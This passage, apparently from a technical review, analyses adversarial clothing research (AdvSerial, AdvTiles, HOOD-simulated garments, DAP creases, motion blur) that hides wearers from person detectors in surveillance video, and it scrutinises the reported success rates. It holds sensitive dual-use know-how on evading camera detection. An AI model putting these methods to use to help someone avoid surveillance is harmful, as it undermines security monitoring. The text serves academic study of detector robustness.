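$T_j(\theta)$ is the movement of bone $j$ in pose $\theta$, and $w_j$ is the share of that movement applied to vertex $v$. Suppose a point on the outside of a sleeve, 5 cm from the centre of the elbow, follows the upper arm and the forearm equally. If the forearm bends by 90 degrees and the upper arm stays still, following only the upper arm would leave the point at (0, −5), and following only the forearm would move it to (5, 0). The formula puts it halfway, at (2.5, −2.5), only 3.5 cm from the elbow. The sleeve bends with the arm but caves in at the joint, where real cloth would stretch over the elbow and crease on the inside.

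A differentiable renderer draws the posed figure under random lights and against random backgrounds. Repeated blocks of the pattern cover about 85% of the body. Huang and colleagues join these blocks along irregular seams, placed where changes to the pattern affect the detector least. They optimise the pattern on flat copies pasted onto photographs of pedestrians, on single rendered poses, and on runs of eight consecutive frames.

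The runs serve to keep the wearer hidden without interruption. Let $\hat S_t$ be close to 1 if the detector misses the wearer in frame $t$ and close to 0 if it does not. The loss for a run of $T$ frames is

$$L_{serial}=1-\frac{\sum_t w_t\hat S_t}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\alpha^{T-t}\Big(1+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\prod_{j=i}^{t-1}\hat S_j\Big)$$

where $w_t$ is now the weight of a frame, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are constants. With both set to 1, the fourth frame has weight 4 if the detector missed the wearer in the first three. If the detector found the wearer in the third frame, the weight is only 1. A detection that ends a long streak of misses therefore costs the most.

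Huang and colleagues printed the pattern and filmed the wearers with a Hikvision surveillance camera, 3 metres above the ground indoors and 5 metres outdoors. The subjects were 5 to 30 metres away, so the outdoor camera looked down at about 9.5 to 45 degrees. With both thresholds at 0.5, YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 392 of 525 images, which is 74.7%, though the paper reports 74.8%. Its mean confidence was 39.38%, compared with 84.30% for people in ordinary clothes.

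The paper also reports a simulated attack success rate of 89.71% against YOLOv2 on a digital test set of 3,696 images. But almost every success rate in that table, including this one, is a multiple of 1/525, and the physical test used 525 images, so it is unclear which images the figure describes.

YOLOv5 detected people wearing the adversarial clothes in 8.73% of frames when they stood and 35.63% when they walked, but detected people in ordinary clothes in every frame. Huang and colleagues attribute the higher rate during walking to limb movement, which covers parts of the pattern and exposes parts of the body that have no pattern. They name better modelling of cloth deformation as future work.

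### What the skeleton leaves out

Skinning suits close-fitting clothes. *DeePSD* (2020), a method for animating garments, has a network learn the weights $w_j$ by itself. It reports that the weights for trouser-like garments were very similar to those of the body underneath. Skirts were weighted mostly to the root joint at the pelvis, since their cloth does not follow either leg. *PGC* (2025) compares a simulated dress with a skinned one. The loose part of the skinned dress was blurred because skinning could not represent its movement.

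Xiang, Prada and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Clothing as a Separate Layer for an Animatable Human Avatar*, explain that skinning cannot precisely reproduce folds and wrinkles in clothing. The sleeves of a T-shirt also slide along the arm, so the same spot on the arm near the cuff is cloth in one frame and skin in the next. A model with a single surface blends the two colours there. The state of the clothing also depends on earlier movement, so Xiang and colleagues predict it from a sequence of poses. With skinning, a given pose always gives the same sleeve shape, whether the arm has just swung forward or has been still for a minute.

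The same limits apply to AdvSerial, whose print stays attached to a mesh that follows the bones. The eight-frame runs test the detector on a moving body, but the cloth never lags behind the body or keeps swinging after it stops.

UV-Attack has a partial advantage because its densities come from footage of a dressed person, so the outline of the clothes can change with the pose. However, the print's coordinates are still tied to body parts, and the print can slide only as far as the random spline moves it. Chen and colleagues' original model also generates a different texture for each pose, which can include wrinkles and their shadows. Li and colleagues replace that texture with the adversarial pattern, which presumably also removes the recorded wrinkles.

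### AdvTiles and a figure that never moves

*AdvSerial* and *AdvTiles* appeared about a month apart, in July and August 2026, and their first authors, Yuanhao Huang and Jinlei Wang, each worked on both papers. *AdvTiles* leaves out body motion entirely.

Wang and colleagues compose the camouflage from 76 small tiles of 64 × 64 pixels. Each tile contains a few regions of colour, and the optimisation can shift the regions, change their size, and make their borders sharper or more irregular. A second set of variables decides which tile goes into which cell of a grid. Like the choice of colours in AdvCaT, this choice needs a gradient, so Wang and colleagues use a "straight-through" version of the Gumbel-softmax:

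$$\hat H=\mathrm{sg}(H-P)+P$$

$P$ contains the probabilities of the tiles for a cell, $H$ is 1 for the most probable tile and 0 for the others, and $\mathrm{sg}$ treats its argument as a constant. $\hat H$ therefore has the value of $H$, which selects a single tile, but the gradient of $P$. Further loss terms encourage varied tiles whose colours and shapes match along their edges. The finished pattern, unlike AdvTexture's, need not repeat at regular intervals.

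Wang and colleagues put the tiles on a human figure made by 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft, coloured ellipsoids and blends them to draw an image. They keep the position, shape and opacity of every ellipsoid fixed and change only the colours of those that form the clothes. During optimisation they vary the camera's viewpoint and distance, the lighting and the background, but the figure's pose and the shape of its clothes stay the same.

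AdvTiles reached an ASR of 97.5% in the digital test on YOLOv5. Wang and colleagues then had the clothes made and compared them with AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage from all sides. They reported a physical ASR above 90% at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The main text does not give the number of wearers or frames, or describe how the wearers moved.

### Why a motionless figure can do so well

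The method with no deformation scored higher than UV-Attack (85%) and AdvSerial (74.8%). However, the three papers used different cameras, detectors and movements, so this ranking is not evidence that modelling the body is useless. Coverage is the best-supported explanation for the ranking. Li and colleagues put their pattern on different parts of the body and measured the ASR each time.

| Parts with the pattern | ASR, Faster R-CNN | ASR, YOLOv3 |
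|---|---|---|
| Upper body | 23.26% | 41.16% |
| Upper body and arms | 47.38% | 64.67% |
| Upper body and thighs | 56.39% | 66.93% |
| Upper body, arms and thighs | 84.35% | 87.68% |

The older patterns that Wang and colleagues repeated over a whole outfit also suggest that covering more of the body helps. AdvTiles covers a T-shirt and trousers, so it has the same advantage. But coverage alone is not enough. Random camouflage on the same clothes rarely hid the figure, and the pattern Li and colleagues trained on one fixed pose did poorly when the pose changed.

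Wang and colleagues argue instead that a pattern of small tiles keeps working when cloth deforms or an arm hides part of it, because each remaining tile still contains a useful cue. Their ablations vary only the size and number of tiles on a figure whose clothes do not deform, so they show which tiles work best on that figure but do not test the claim about real cloth. A result in *AdvSerial* also counts against relying on repetition alone. When Huang and colleagues tested AdvTexture's repeating pattern, the detection rate was 8.42% for standing people and 53.28% for walking people.

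That difference makes it a serious possibility that the wearers of AdvTiles moved gently. If they mostly stood or turned slowly, their clothes would have stayed close to the shape of the frozen figure, and the deformations it lacks would hardly have mattered. No ablation in the paper can confirm or rule this out, because that would require footage of the same clothes during different movements.

The ablations of pose in the other two papers seem to disagree. Sampling poses added about 60 points for Li and colleagues, but adding posed figures raised the ASR for Huang and colleagues only from 82.75% to 84.25%, and by 2.3 points when the other components were already in place. Differences between the tests probably explain much of this. Li and colleagues tested on a wide range of poses, while Huang and colleagues focused on pedestrians, who mostly stay upright. Their version without posed figures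 may also have learned something about pose from the photographs of real pedestrians in its training data. A fixed upright figure may be good enough for a pattern worn only by people standing or strolling, but much too narrow if the wearer also sits, crouches or reaches for a shelf.

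## Creases, simulated cloth and motion blur

Clothes animated by a skeleton bend with the body but never wrinkle, and they stop the moment the body stops. To include wrinkles in training, a designer can draw creases onto the flat print, which takes almost no computing, or simulate how fabric hangs and swings on a moving body, which takes far more.

### A crease drawn by formula

*DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) draws creases onto its "dynamic adversarial patch", a chest print that resembles an ordinary picture, for example of a dog. The loss penalises the detector's response to the person, differences from the picture and roughness. At each step, the program varies the patch's rotation, size, noise, brightness and contrast, then applies the "creases transformation".

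For each crease, the program picks a random point $(x_0,y_0)$ on the patch and a vector $v$ for the direction of the crease. It moves every pixel by $m(x,y)\,v$, with

$$m(x,y)=1-\frac{\sin^2\theta\,\big[(x-x_0)^2+(y-y_0)^2\big]}{w^2+h^2}$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the patch, and $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the line from the chosen point to the pixel. The top of the fraction is the square of the pixel's distance $d$ from the crease line, so the formula shortens to $m=1-d^2/(w^2+h^2)$. Pixels on the line move by the whole vector, and pixels further away move less.

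In a patch of 300 × 300 pixels with the point in the centre and a horizontal vector of 60 pixels, the middle row moves 60 pixels sideways. The top and bottom rows lie 150 pixels from the middle row and move 60 × (1 − 22,500/180,000) = 52.5 pixels. A straight vertical stripe therefore becomes a shallow curve, 7.5 pixels deep.

The drawn crease is very mild. All pixels at the same distance from the crease line move by the same amount, so rows of the print slide past each other and no row gets shorter. Guesmi and colleagues describe the operation as compressing the pixels, but the published formula leaves the area of every piece of the pattern unchanged. A thin-plate spline can squeeze the print, but neither method hides a strip of it or darkens the fold. The drawn crease is more practical because the program can generate a new one at every step without checkerboard footage.

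To test the patch, Guesmi and colleagues applied random deformations to the prints in a standard set of pedestrian photographs. They compared the patch with a natural-looking one from a generator network trained without such deformations. The table gives the detector's average precision (AP), which is lower when the patch works better.

| Detector | Natural-looking patch, flat | Natural-looking patch, deformed | Their patch, flat | Their patch, deformed |
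|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 34.93% | 77.37% | 32.63% | 37.70% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 10.02% | 69.20% | 6.54% | 15.44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 42.47% | 75.1% | 19.19% | 30.60% |
| YOLOv7 | 60.78% | 72.46% | 17.72% | 36.67% |

The older patch, trained without deformation, nearly stopped working on three of the four detectors, which shows how fragile such a pattern can be. But the test deformations resemble those used to train the new patch. The ablations remove loss terms and keep the creases, so they do not show how much the creases contributed.

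Training on more deformations can also weaken a patch. When Guesmi and colleagues added noise, rotation and creases to the training of the generator-based patch, the detector's AP rose from 23.43% to 29.82%. Wu and colleagues had earlier seen a similar problem with one shirt, whose pattern was trained under thin-plate-spline warps. They attributed its disappointing results to the difficulty of training with such transformations, because the pattern had also performed worse than the others in digital tests.

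For the physical test, one man wore the two patches on T-shirts about three metres from a camera. He moved back and forth and from side to side, deliberately crumpled the print hard, and sometimes covered it with his hand for comparison. The results are hard to interpret. YOLOv3-tiny apparently missed him in 92.01% of the frames in which the new print was visible, but also in 40.33% of those in which it was covered, so this small detector often lost him anyway. Guesmi and colleagues also describe the 92.01% as the share of misses that the patch caused, and their abstract gives a physical success rate of 65%.

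### One time step in a cloth simulator

Conventional cloth simulators calculate how forces move the fabric by solving the equations of motion for every vertex of the garment mesh, which is slow. In *HOOD*, Grigorev, Thomaszewski and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to predict this motion faster, for garments and body shapes that were not in its training data.

HOOD takes a garment mesh, the moving body and a description of the fabric as input. The parameters $\mu$ and $\lambda$ set how strongly the cloth resists stretching and changes of area, a bending coefficient sets how strongly it resists folding, and the density sets its weight. The network also receives the velocity and mass of each garment vertex, and the current and undeformed length and direction of each mesh edge. An extra edge links each garment vertex that is close to the body to the nearest body vertex.

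One time step then runs as follows.

1. The network updates the numbers stored on every edge from the two vertices at its ends.
2. It updates every vertex from the edges that meet there, including those that lead to the body.
3. It repeats both updates until they have run 15 times, so that a pull in one place affects the cloth further away.
4. It turns the numbers at each vertex into an acceleration, from which the program calculates the new velocity and the new position.

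The new positions are the starting point for the next step. With 15 rounds on an ordinary mesh, a tug at the shoulder could reach vertices at most 15 edges away in one step, and the cloth would look rubbery. HOOD therefore adds coarser versions of the mesh with longer edges, which extend the reach to 48 edges for about the same amount of computation.

The network learned without any examples of real or simulated cloth. Its training loss is an energy that depends on the new vertex positions:

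$$L=L_{stretching}+L_{bending}+L_{gravity}+L_{friction}+L_{collision}+L_{inertia}$$

The collision term grows when cloth comes too close to the skin or enters the body, and the friction term when cloth slides along it. The inertia term makes cloth lag and swing. In its usual form, it is smallest when a vertex continues at its present velocity:

$$L_{inertia}=\frac{m}{2\Delta t^2}\left\lVert x^{t+1}-(2x^t-x^{t-1})\right\rVert^2$$

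Suppose a point on the hem was at 0 cm one step ago and is now at 1 cm, where the fabric's forces would hold it. Inertia alone would carry it to 2 cm. If the fabric's pull is as strong as the inertia, the sum of the two terms is smallest at 1.5 cm, and if it is three times as strong, at 1.25 cm. The hem overshoots in both cases, which a skinned hem never does. Minimising the sum solves one step of implicit Euler, a standard stable way of computing motion.

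### Where HOOD's cloth goes wrong

Grigorev and colleagues showed thirty participants pairs of videos of the same garment in the same motion and asked which garment looked and behaved more realistically. Participants clearly preferred HOOD to two other learned methods and were almost evenly split between HOOD and ARCSim, a conventional simulator. This is evidence that the cloth looks plausible, but a designer cannot learn from it how far a particular fold would be from the same fold on a real shirt.

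The comparison with ARCSim also covered only the four easier motion sequences, because ARCSim could not resolve the many self-collisions in the four harder ones. HOOD doesn't model contact between layers of cloth, so they can pass through each other in deep folds or where a shirt overlaps trousers. A renderer draws only the layer nearest the camera, so folds can still hide strips of a printed pattern, but sometimes the wrong layer will be in front.

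HOOD may also fail when the body moves faster than it did in training. When parts of the body overlap, such as when the 3D model's arm sinks into its side, the network can attach a piece of the shirt to the wrong part of the body.

### A walk in simulated clothes

Zhou and colleagues used HOOD to design a short-sleeved top, long trousers and a hat. They transferred product photographs of Southeast Asian-style clothes to the texture maps of the 3D garments. A clustering program then reduced each garment to six printable colours and up to 600 control points per colour. Finally, they used AdvCaT's generator, in which moving the control points shifts the borders between colour patches.

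The walk is interpolated from nine key poses of the SMPL body, with 12 frames added between each pose and the next, including from the last back to the first. This gives a loop of 9 × 12 + 1 = 109 frames. The main text instead describes a sequence as 12 interpolated key poses followed by 4 still frames. The figure is a man of standard size who walks forward at about 1 metre per second.

HOOD computes how the top and trousers move during this walk. For each training episode, the program draws a new fabric from these ranges.

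| Property | Lowest | Highest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to stretching, $\mu$ | 15,909 | 63,636 | 4 |
| Resistance to change of area, $\lambda$ | 3,535 | 93,334 | 26 |
| Resistance to bending | $6.37\times10^{-8}$ | $1.31\times10^{-3}$ | about 20,000 |
| Density | 0.0434 | 0.7 | 16 |

Bending stiffness varies by far the most and largely determines whether cloth gathers in many narrow creases or a few broad folds. The hat is a rigid dome.

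Zhou and colleagues also pin some vertices at the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband to points on the body, because simulated clothes otherwise drift out of place during a long sequence. Real waistbands stay roughly in place, but the neckline and shoulders of a loose T-shirt slide around, so the pinned shirt lacks some of the sliding that AdvCaT's random texture warp imitates.

A differentiable renderer then draws the clothed figure under varied light and in front of one of 2,000 background photographs. The camera is 4 metres away, 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal and on any side of the walker, and it keeps its position for the whole episode. The training uses YOLOv3 as the detector. Zhou and colleagues write that the gradient passes back through the renderer and the simulator, but it doesn't need to pass through the simulator, because a shirt's colours don't affect how it moves.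 Their approach should therefore also work with a conventional simulator, and a designer could compute the motion once and reuse it.

### Weighting the frames in which the wearer shows

An average over a whole walk can hide one bad moment. Zhou and colleagues therefore give more weight to the frames in which the detector is most confident. If $L_t$ is the confidence in frame $t$ of the box that best matches the wearer, the loss for a sequence of $T$ frames is

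$$L_{seq}=w_1L_1+\dots+w_TL_T,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{2L_t}}{e^{2L_1}+e^{2L_2}+\dots+e^{2L_T}}$$

The optimisation treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient. For four frames with confidences of 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are 0.59, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.12. The first frame, in which the detector is most confident, gets more than half of the total weight, compared with a quarter in a plain average.

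In a longer sequence the effect is weaker. If one frame out of 109 has a confidence of 0.9 and all the others 0.1, that frame gets a weight of 4.4%, about five times its share in a plain average. Since confidence lies between 0 and 1, no frame can weigh more than $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much as another. The loss therefore depends mostly on typical frames, with moderate extra weight on the worst ones.

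### Three scores for a video

The evaluation uses a confidence threshold of 0.3 and an IoU threshold of 0.1. The sequence-level attack success rate (SeqASR) is the share of undetected frames in each video, averaged over all $V$ videos:

$$\mathrm{SeqASR}=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\frac{\#\{t:\ \mathrm{conf}_v[t]<0.3\ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{IoU}_v[t]<0.1\}}{T_v}$$

The non-detection rate (NDR) is the share of videos in which the detector never finds the wearer, meaning that the highest confidence and the highest IoU in the video both stay below their thresholds. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure borrowed from finance, is the detector's mean confidence in the highest-confidence tenth of each video's frames, averaged over videos. A low CVaR is good for the wearer.

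If a ten-frame video has a confidence of 0.05 in nine frames and 0.8 in one, with a well-placed box, it counts as 90% in the SeqASR average and 80% in the CVaR average, and it fails the NDR test.

For the main digital test, the appendix lists 432 videos, covering four camera heights, 36 directions and three backgrounds for each combination. Each video has 218 frames, so the figure probably goes through its 109-frame training walk twice. The backgrounds are new, but the walk, the simulator and the range of camera angles are the same as in training, so the test measures how well the pattern performs under the conditions Zhou and colleagues designed it for.

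In the more demanding physical test, Zhou and colleagues transferred the pattern to polyester, had the clothes sewn, and filmed them from a height of 2.5 to 3 metres. For each set of clothes, they recorded two indoor and two outdoor videos from each of 12 directions, for a total of 48 videos of about three seconds each.

### Removing the hat, the sequence loss and the simulator

The full method reached a SeqASR of 94.7% in the digital test and 86.2% in the physical test. Zhou and colleagues then removed one component at a time and repeated both tests, printing new clothes for the physical one.

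| Version | SeqASR, digital | SeqASR, physical | CVaR, digital | CVaR, physical | NDR, digital | NDR, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.7% | 86.2% | 22.0% | 51.6% | 73.6% | 39.6% |
| No patterned hat | 70.9% | 61.7% | 60.5% | 73.5% | 22.2% | 12.5% |
| No sequence-level optimisation | 86.1% | 71.3% | 41.8% | 77.0% | 43.1% | 4.2% |
| No HOOD | 58.3% | 56.6% | 73.9% | 84.5% | 13.9% | 2.1% |

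With 48 videos per version, the physical NDR figures correspond to 19, 6, 2 and 1 videos. The full method's lead is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 4.2% and 2.1% comes from a single video.

Even the full method often fails for a noticeable time. The detector found the wearer in 13.8% of the physical frames on average, and all of these frames came from the 60.4% of videos that failed the NDR test. In those videos it found the wearer in at least 23% of the frames, or roughly 0.7 seconds out of three. A tracking program could pick up a person from that many detections. Zhou and colleagues give no results for ordinary clothes, so the steep camera angle may explain some of the misses.

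The hat involves no cloth simulation, yet removing its pattern lowered the physical SeqASR by 24.5 points, compared with 29.6 points for removing HOOD. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the head's importance for detecting people, and the camera angle probably adds to the effect. Seen from 65 degrees above the horizontal, an upright surface such as a shirt front appears at $\cos 65^\circ$ = 42% of its height, while a level surface such as the top of a hat keeps $\sin 65^\circ$ = 91% of its depth. At eye level, the top of the hat would hardly be visible.

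Optimising frame by frame mainly harmed continuity. Clothes optimised this way hid the wearer in 71.3% of the physical frames, more than the clothes without the hat, but only 2 of 48 videos passed the NDR test. Their CVaR was also higher than without the hat, meaning that they failed more clearly when they failed. Since the softmax weights change the loss only moderately, much of the gain may come from optimising over whole sequences rather than from the weighting.

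The pattern also worked on detectors not used in its training. In the physical test, its SeqASR was 84.1% on YOLOv8, 80.9% on YOLOX, 69.6% on SSD and 62.8% on Deformable DETR. In the digital test, it was between 84.8% and 95.0% on the same four detectors. The four versions in the ablation ranked in the same order by SeqASR in both tests. By CVaR and NDR, the clothes made without sequence-level optimisation did better than those without the patterned hat in the digital test but worse in the physical one.

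### Is the simulator indispensable?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that HOOD "proves indispensable for real-world generalization". The physical test supports this to some extent, since clothes made without HOOD scored 30 points lower on real cloth. The 36-point drop in the digital test is weaker evidence, because that test presumably uses cloth simulated by HOOD, which would favour the pattern trained on it.

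Zhou and colleagues do not say what replaced the simulator in their ablation, which makes the result hard to interpret. The clothes may have followed the skeleton, as in linear blend skinning, or kept one fixed shape while the body moved. Skinning approximates close-fitting clothes reasonably well, but rigid clothes would let arms and legs poke through, putting any pattern trained on them at a disadvantage. HOOD did better than the replacement, but without knowing what the replacement was, readers cannot tell whether a method that needs less computation would have done as well.

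A pattern can work fairly well on simulated folds without being trained on any. AdvTexture's training never involves a 3D garment, yet in Zhou and colleagues' digital test on simulated cloth, it reached a SeqASR of 80.7% and an NDR of 36.8%, compared with 58.3% and 13.9% for their own pattern without HOOD.

The full method still beat AdvTexture by 14 points and had twice its NDR, but it had other advantages besides the simulator. Its training covered the same steep camera angles as the test and optimised over whole sequences. The hat may also affect the comparison. If Zhou and colleagues left it plain when they tested AdvTexture, the fair comparison is with their clothes without a patterned hat, which scored 70.9%, about 10 points less than AdvTexture.

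AdvTexture is also less constrained than the pattern of Zhou and colleagues. It can use any colours and shapes, and people rate it as very unnatural, whereas the other pattern starts from a shop photograph and is limited to six colours. A conspicuous texture is probably strong enough to work even when folds hide or distort part of it, but a more constrained one may need training on realistic folds to make the most of its limited colours and shapes. AdvCaT, which is similarly constrained, gained 67 points in physical tests from random smooth warps, although its wearers only turned on the spot.

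There is good evidence that a restrained pattern needs to be trained on deformed clothes, but much less evidence that the deformations have to obey physics. To test whether they do, someone would have to print versions of the same pattern trained on skinned clothes, random warps and HOOD's simulated cloth, with the same loss and cameras, and film people walking in them. The test should also include AdvTexture, since Zhou and colleagues filmed only their own clothes.

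### Denim, cotton and chiffon

If the exact behaviour of cloth affects detection, changing the fabric should change the results. Zhou and colleagues tested this with three simulated T-shirts, using 432 videos for each fabric. They took the fabric settings from the 10%, 50% and 90% points of the training range and labelled them silk or chiffon, cotton, and denim. If those points lie on a logarithmic scale, the denim's bending stiffness would be almost 3,000 times that of the chiffon.

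| Pattern | Denim | Cotton | Chiffon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 91.0% | 90.1% | 92.2% |
| AdvTexture | 79.9% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| AdvCaT | 38.6% | 39.3% | 39.7% |

The figures from Zhou and colleagues do not support their claim that all the earlier patterns degrade substantially when the material changes. The largest change for any pattern in the test, including two older ones left out of the table, is 4.1 points, while the results for individual videos have a spread of 12 to 34 points. All the patterns, including their own, are stable across fabrics, although AdvCaT is stable at a low level.

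This weakens the case for simulating cloth physics precisely. AdvTexture and AdvCaT were never trained on simulated fabric, so if fine differences in folding mattered much, they should have scored clearly differently on stiff denim and limp chiffon. The detector may respond mainly to large areas of colour, which look similar on any fabric from 4 metres away. HOOD's folds may also differ less between fabrics than real ones do. Filming the same pattern on real denim and real chiffon would distinguish these explanations, but the physical clothes were all polyester.

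### What motion blur does to a print

A camera collects light for a short time in each frame, and the colour of any point on the clothes that moves across the picture during that time smears along its path. The length of the smear is the speed multiplied by the exposure time. With a 1/50 second exposure, the chest of someone walking past at 1 metre per second smears over 2 cm of cloth, and a forearm swinging at 3 metres per second smears over 6 cm.

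For regular stripes at right angles to the movement, the remaining contrast is

$$C=\left|\frac{\sin(\pi\ell/p)}{\pi\ell/p}\right|$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the smear and $p$ is the distance from one stripe to the next.

| Distance between stripes | Contrast left on the chest | Contrast left on the forearm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 94% | 50% |
| 4 cm | 64% | 21%, with light and dark swapped |

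Motion blur removes detail only along the direction of movement, so stripes that run that way keep all their contrast. It affects a swinging sleeve much more than the chest beside it, and someone walking straight towards the camera hardly blurs.

Designers who include blur in training mostly use a simpler kind than motion blur. *DOEPatch* (2023), which also warps its T-shirt pattern with a thin-plate spline, applies a Gaussian blur that grows stronger as the person gets smaller in the picture. This blur imitates distance and softens the print equally in all directions. A pattern that survives it has to rely on large shapes, which should also help against motion blur, but the training does not include a sharp chest next to a smeared arm. Zhou and colleagues do not list blur among their random changes, so their training frames show the walker without motion blur.

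Their tests of the physical clothes included real motion blur, but only a limited amount. They filmed at 60 frames per second, which limits each exposure to at most 1/60 of a second. A camera recording at 15 frames per second can expose each frame four times as long, and in dim light it may have to.

Motion blur can also hide people without an adversarial print. In *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020) note that blur from moving objects is common in practice, and they built an attack that misleads networks with natural-looking motion blur alone. Anyone who tests adversarial clothes on a fast-moving wearer therefore needs footage of the same movements in ordinary clothes, or detections missed because of blur will be attributed to the pattern.

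A small experiment with toy cars suggests that a printed pattern can still fool a detector when blurred by motion. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a way of training detectors for aerial images to resist printed patches. The researchers filmed three palm-sized cars with pull-back motors because driving real cars fast in a small space would be dangerous. With the patch on a moving car, the undefended detector's confidence was 0.11, and a detector trained with the new method reached 0.59. In a separate physical test without motion blur, the figures were 0.01 and 0.75. The patch still worked on the undefended detector when blurred, though perhaps a little less well. But a toy car is rigid and all of it moves at the same speed, so the result applies better to a print on the chest than to one on a swinging sleeve.

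## How much evasion is lost when the wearer turns, poses or walks away

An attack success rate (ASR) averages over a whole test, so it does not show when the clothes fail. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, AdvCaT scored 85.94% over full turns, so Faster R-CNN detected the wearers in 27 of 192 frames, equivalent to about 51 degrees of each turn. If those frames all showed the wearers from the same direction, a camera on that side would detect them every time.

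Evasion can drop when part of the print goes out of view, when the cloth distorts the rest, or when the wearer is too small in the picture for the camera to resolve the pattern. Detectors also miss some people whatever they wear, and miss more in awkward views, which makes any pattern seem more effective there.

### Subtracting the people the detector misses anyway

Suppose a detector misses people in ordinary clothes in a share $b$ of the frames from some direction. An adversarial pattern can then make a difference only in the remaining $1-b$. If it hides the wearer in a share $a$ of those frames, then

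$$\mathrm{ASR}=b+(1-b)\,a\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-b}{1-b}$$

Wang and colleagues rendered a 3D figure in adversarial clothes and in random camouflage from several directions, distances and heights, and ran YOLOv5 on the images. Seen from the side, the figure escaped detection in 77.0% of images in AdvCaT and 49.3% in random camouflage. AdvCaT therefore hid it in $(77.0-49.3)/(100-49.3)$, or about 55%, of the images in which YOLOv5 would otherwise have found it. At 45 degrees the two miss rates were 19.6% and 14.1%, and the same calculation gives about 6%.

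The formula assumes that any figure the detector misses in ordinary clothes would also be missed in adversarial clothes. But a bright print could make a figure stand out at night, and a quarter of the backgrounds in this test are night scenes. The formula would then understate how many figures the pattern hides. If AdvCaT had made half of the otherwise missed figures visible at 45 degrees, it would have hidden 15% of the others, not the 6% that the formula gives.

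Random camouflage is also an imperfect substitute for ordinary clothes. The chest patch of Thys and colleagues hid the figure less often than random camouflage at every angle, distance and height that Wang and colleagues tested. At 3 metres it hid the figure in 1.4% of images, against 16.8% for random camouflage, so the formula gives the patch an impossible share of −19%. The figure presumably wore plain clothes around the patch, and busy camouflage makes the detector miss some figures on its own. The true $b$ for plain clothes is therefore probably lower than the rate for random camouflage. With the patch's 26.0% as the baseline for the side view, AdvCaT's share would be 69%.

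Dividing by $1-b$ magnifies errors, so when $b$ is near one half, a 2-point error in the ASR becomes a 4-point error in the corrected figure. The breakdown also evidently uses harder images than Wang and colleagues' overall test. YOLOv5 missed random camouflage in 14.1% to 49.3% of images in the breakdown, compared with 12.8% in the overall test. Comparisons within the breakdown are more reliable than its absolute figures.

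Few other papers allow the same correction. Xu and colleagues report a low miss rate for ordinary clothes, which would take at most about 1 point off their 57%, but they give it only for the whole test, not by angle, pose or distance. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* also plots its random-colour control by angle. AdvCaT's 85.94% needs no correction, because Faster R-CNN never missed people wearing the random camouflage. Huang and colleagues, who designed *AdvSerial*, have a control in ordinary clothes, Zhang and colleagues have one only for their digital tests, and Zhou and colleagues have none.

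### Turning

Xu and colleagues used two phones to film five people who had not appeared in their earlier footage, and plotted their T-shirt's attack success rate (ASR) by angle. The shirt worked well up to 20 degrees, but its ASR dropped sharply at 30, whether or not training included thin-plate splines. They attribute the drop to part of the pattern going out of view.

Geometry suggests this is only part of the reason. In the earlier example of a chest print on a cylindrical torso, the whole print stays visible until the wearer has turned by 50 degrees, and its apparent width shrinks only from 94% of its frontal width at 20 degrees to 87% at 30. The body itself therefore hides little or nothing between those two angles, though the near arm may start to cover the edge of the print in that range. The detection threshold may also exaggerate the drop, since a gradual rise in confidence from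 0.6 to 0.8 is recorded as a change from missing the person to finding them.

Hu, Huang and colleagues used flat images to measure how evasion changes when part of the print is out of view. They slid a patch-sized window away from the patch's original position and pasted the window's contents onto photographs of pedestrians. At a shift of 0 the window shows the whole patch, and at a shift of 1 it shows none. Thys and colleagues' patch became steadily weaker as the shift grew. Repeating the patch only reduced the loss, while AdvTexture hardly changed. The test involves no cloth, lighting or body shape, so missing print alone can stop a single patch from working.

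On real people, AdvTexture's mean attack success rate (ASR) against YOLOv2 was close to 100% from the front and back. This mean covers nine confidence thresholds, so YOLOv2 hardly ever gave the wearer a well-placed box with a confidence above even 0.1. The rate fell near 90 and 270 degrees, when the wearer was side-on to the camera.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar curve for their patterned shirt and trousers. From the front, the ASR exceeded 80% against each of their nine defences, and most of the defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on. Against the undefended Faster R-CNN, the ASR was 96.09% over a full turn. It averaged 99.22% in a separate test from the front and back only, so turning lowered it by about 3 points. A detector that is already vulnerable to the pattern seems to be fooled even when only a strip of it is visible.

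Wang and colleagues' digital results show how much the correction can matter. Each table cell gives the published ASR followed by the corrected share. AdvReal here is a patch, not a repeated texture, and 0 degrees is presumably the front.

| Direction | Random camouflage | AdvReal | AdvCaT | AdvTiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 24.0% | 80.8% → 75% | 49.0% → 33% | 98.3% → 98% |
| 45° | 14.1% | 51.1% → 43% | 19.6% → 6% | 97.3% → 97% |
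| 90° | 49.3% | 46.6% → −5% | 77.0% → 55% | 96.1% → 92% |
| 135° | 29.5% | 66.5% → 52% | 37.2% → 11% | 95.2% → 93% |
| 180° | 37.6% | 90.7% → 85% | 44.9% → 12% | 99.7% → 99.5% |
| 270° | 48.4% | 49.7% → 3% | 66.5% → 35% | 98.6% → 97% |

The published figures suggest that AdvReal still hides the wearer about half the time from either side. After correction for the detector's own failures, no evasion remains, as expected when the camera cannot see the patch. AdvTiles stays above 95% in all six directions before correction and above 90% after it, so its result does not depend on those failures.

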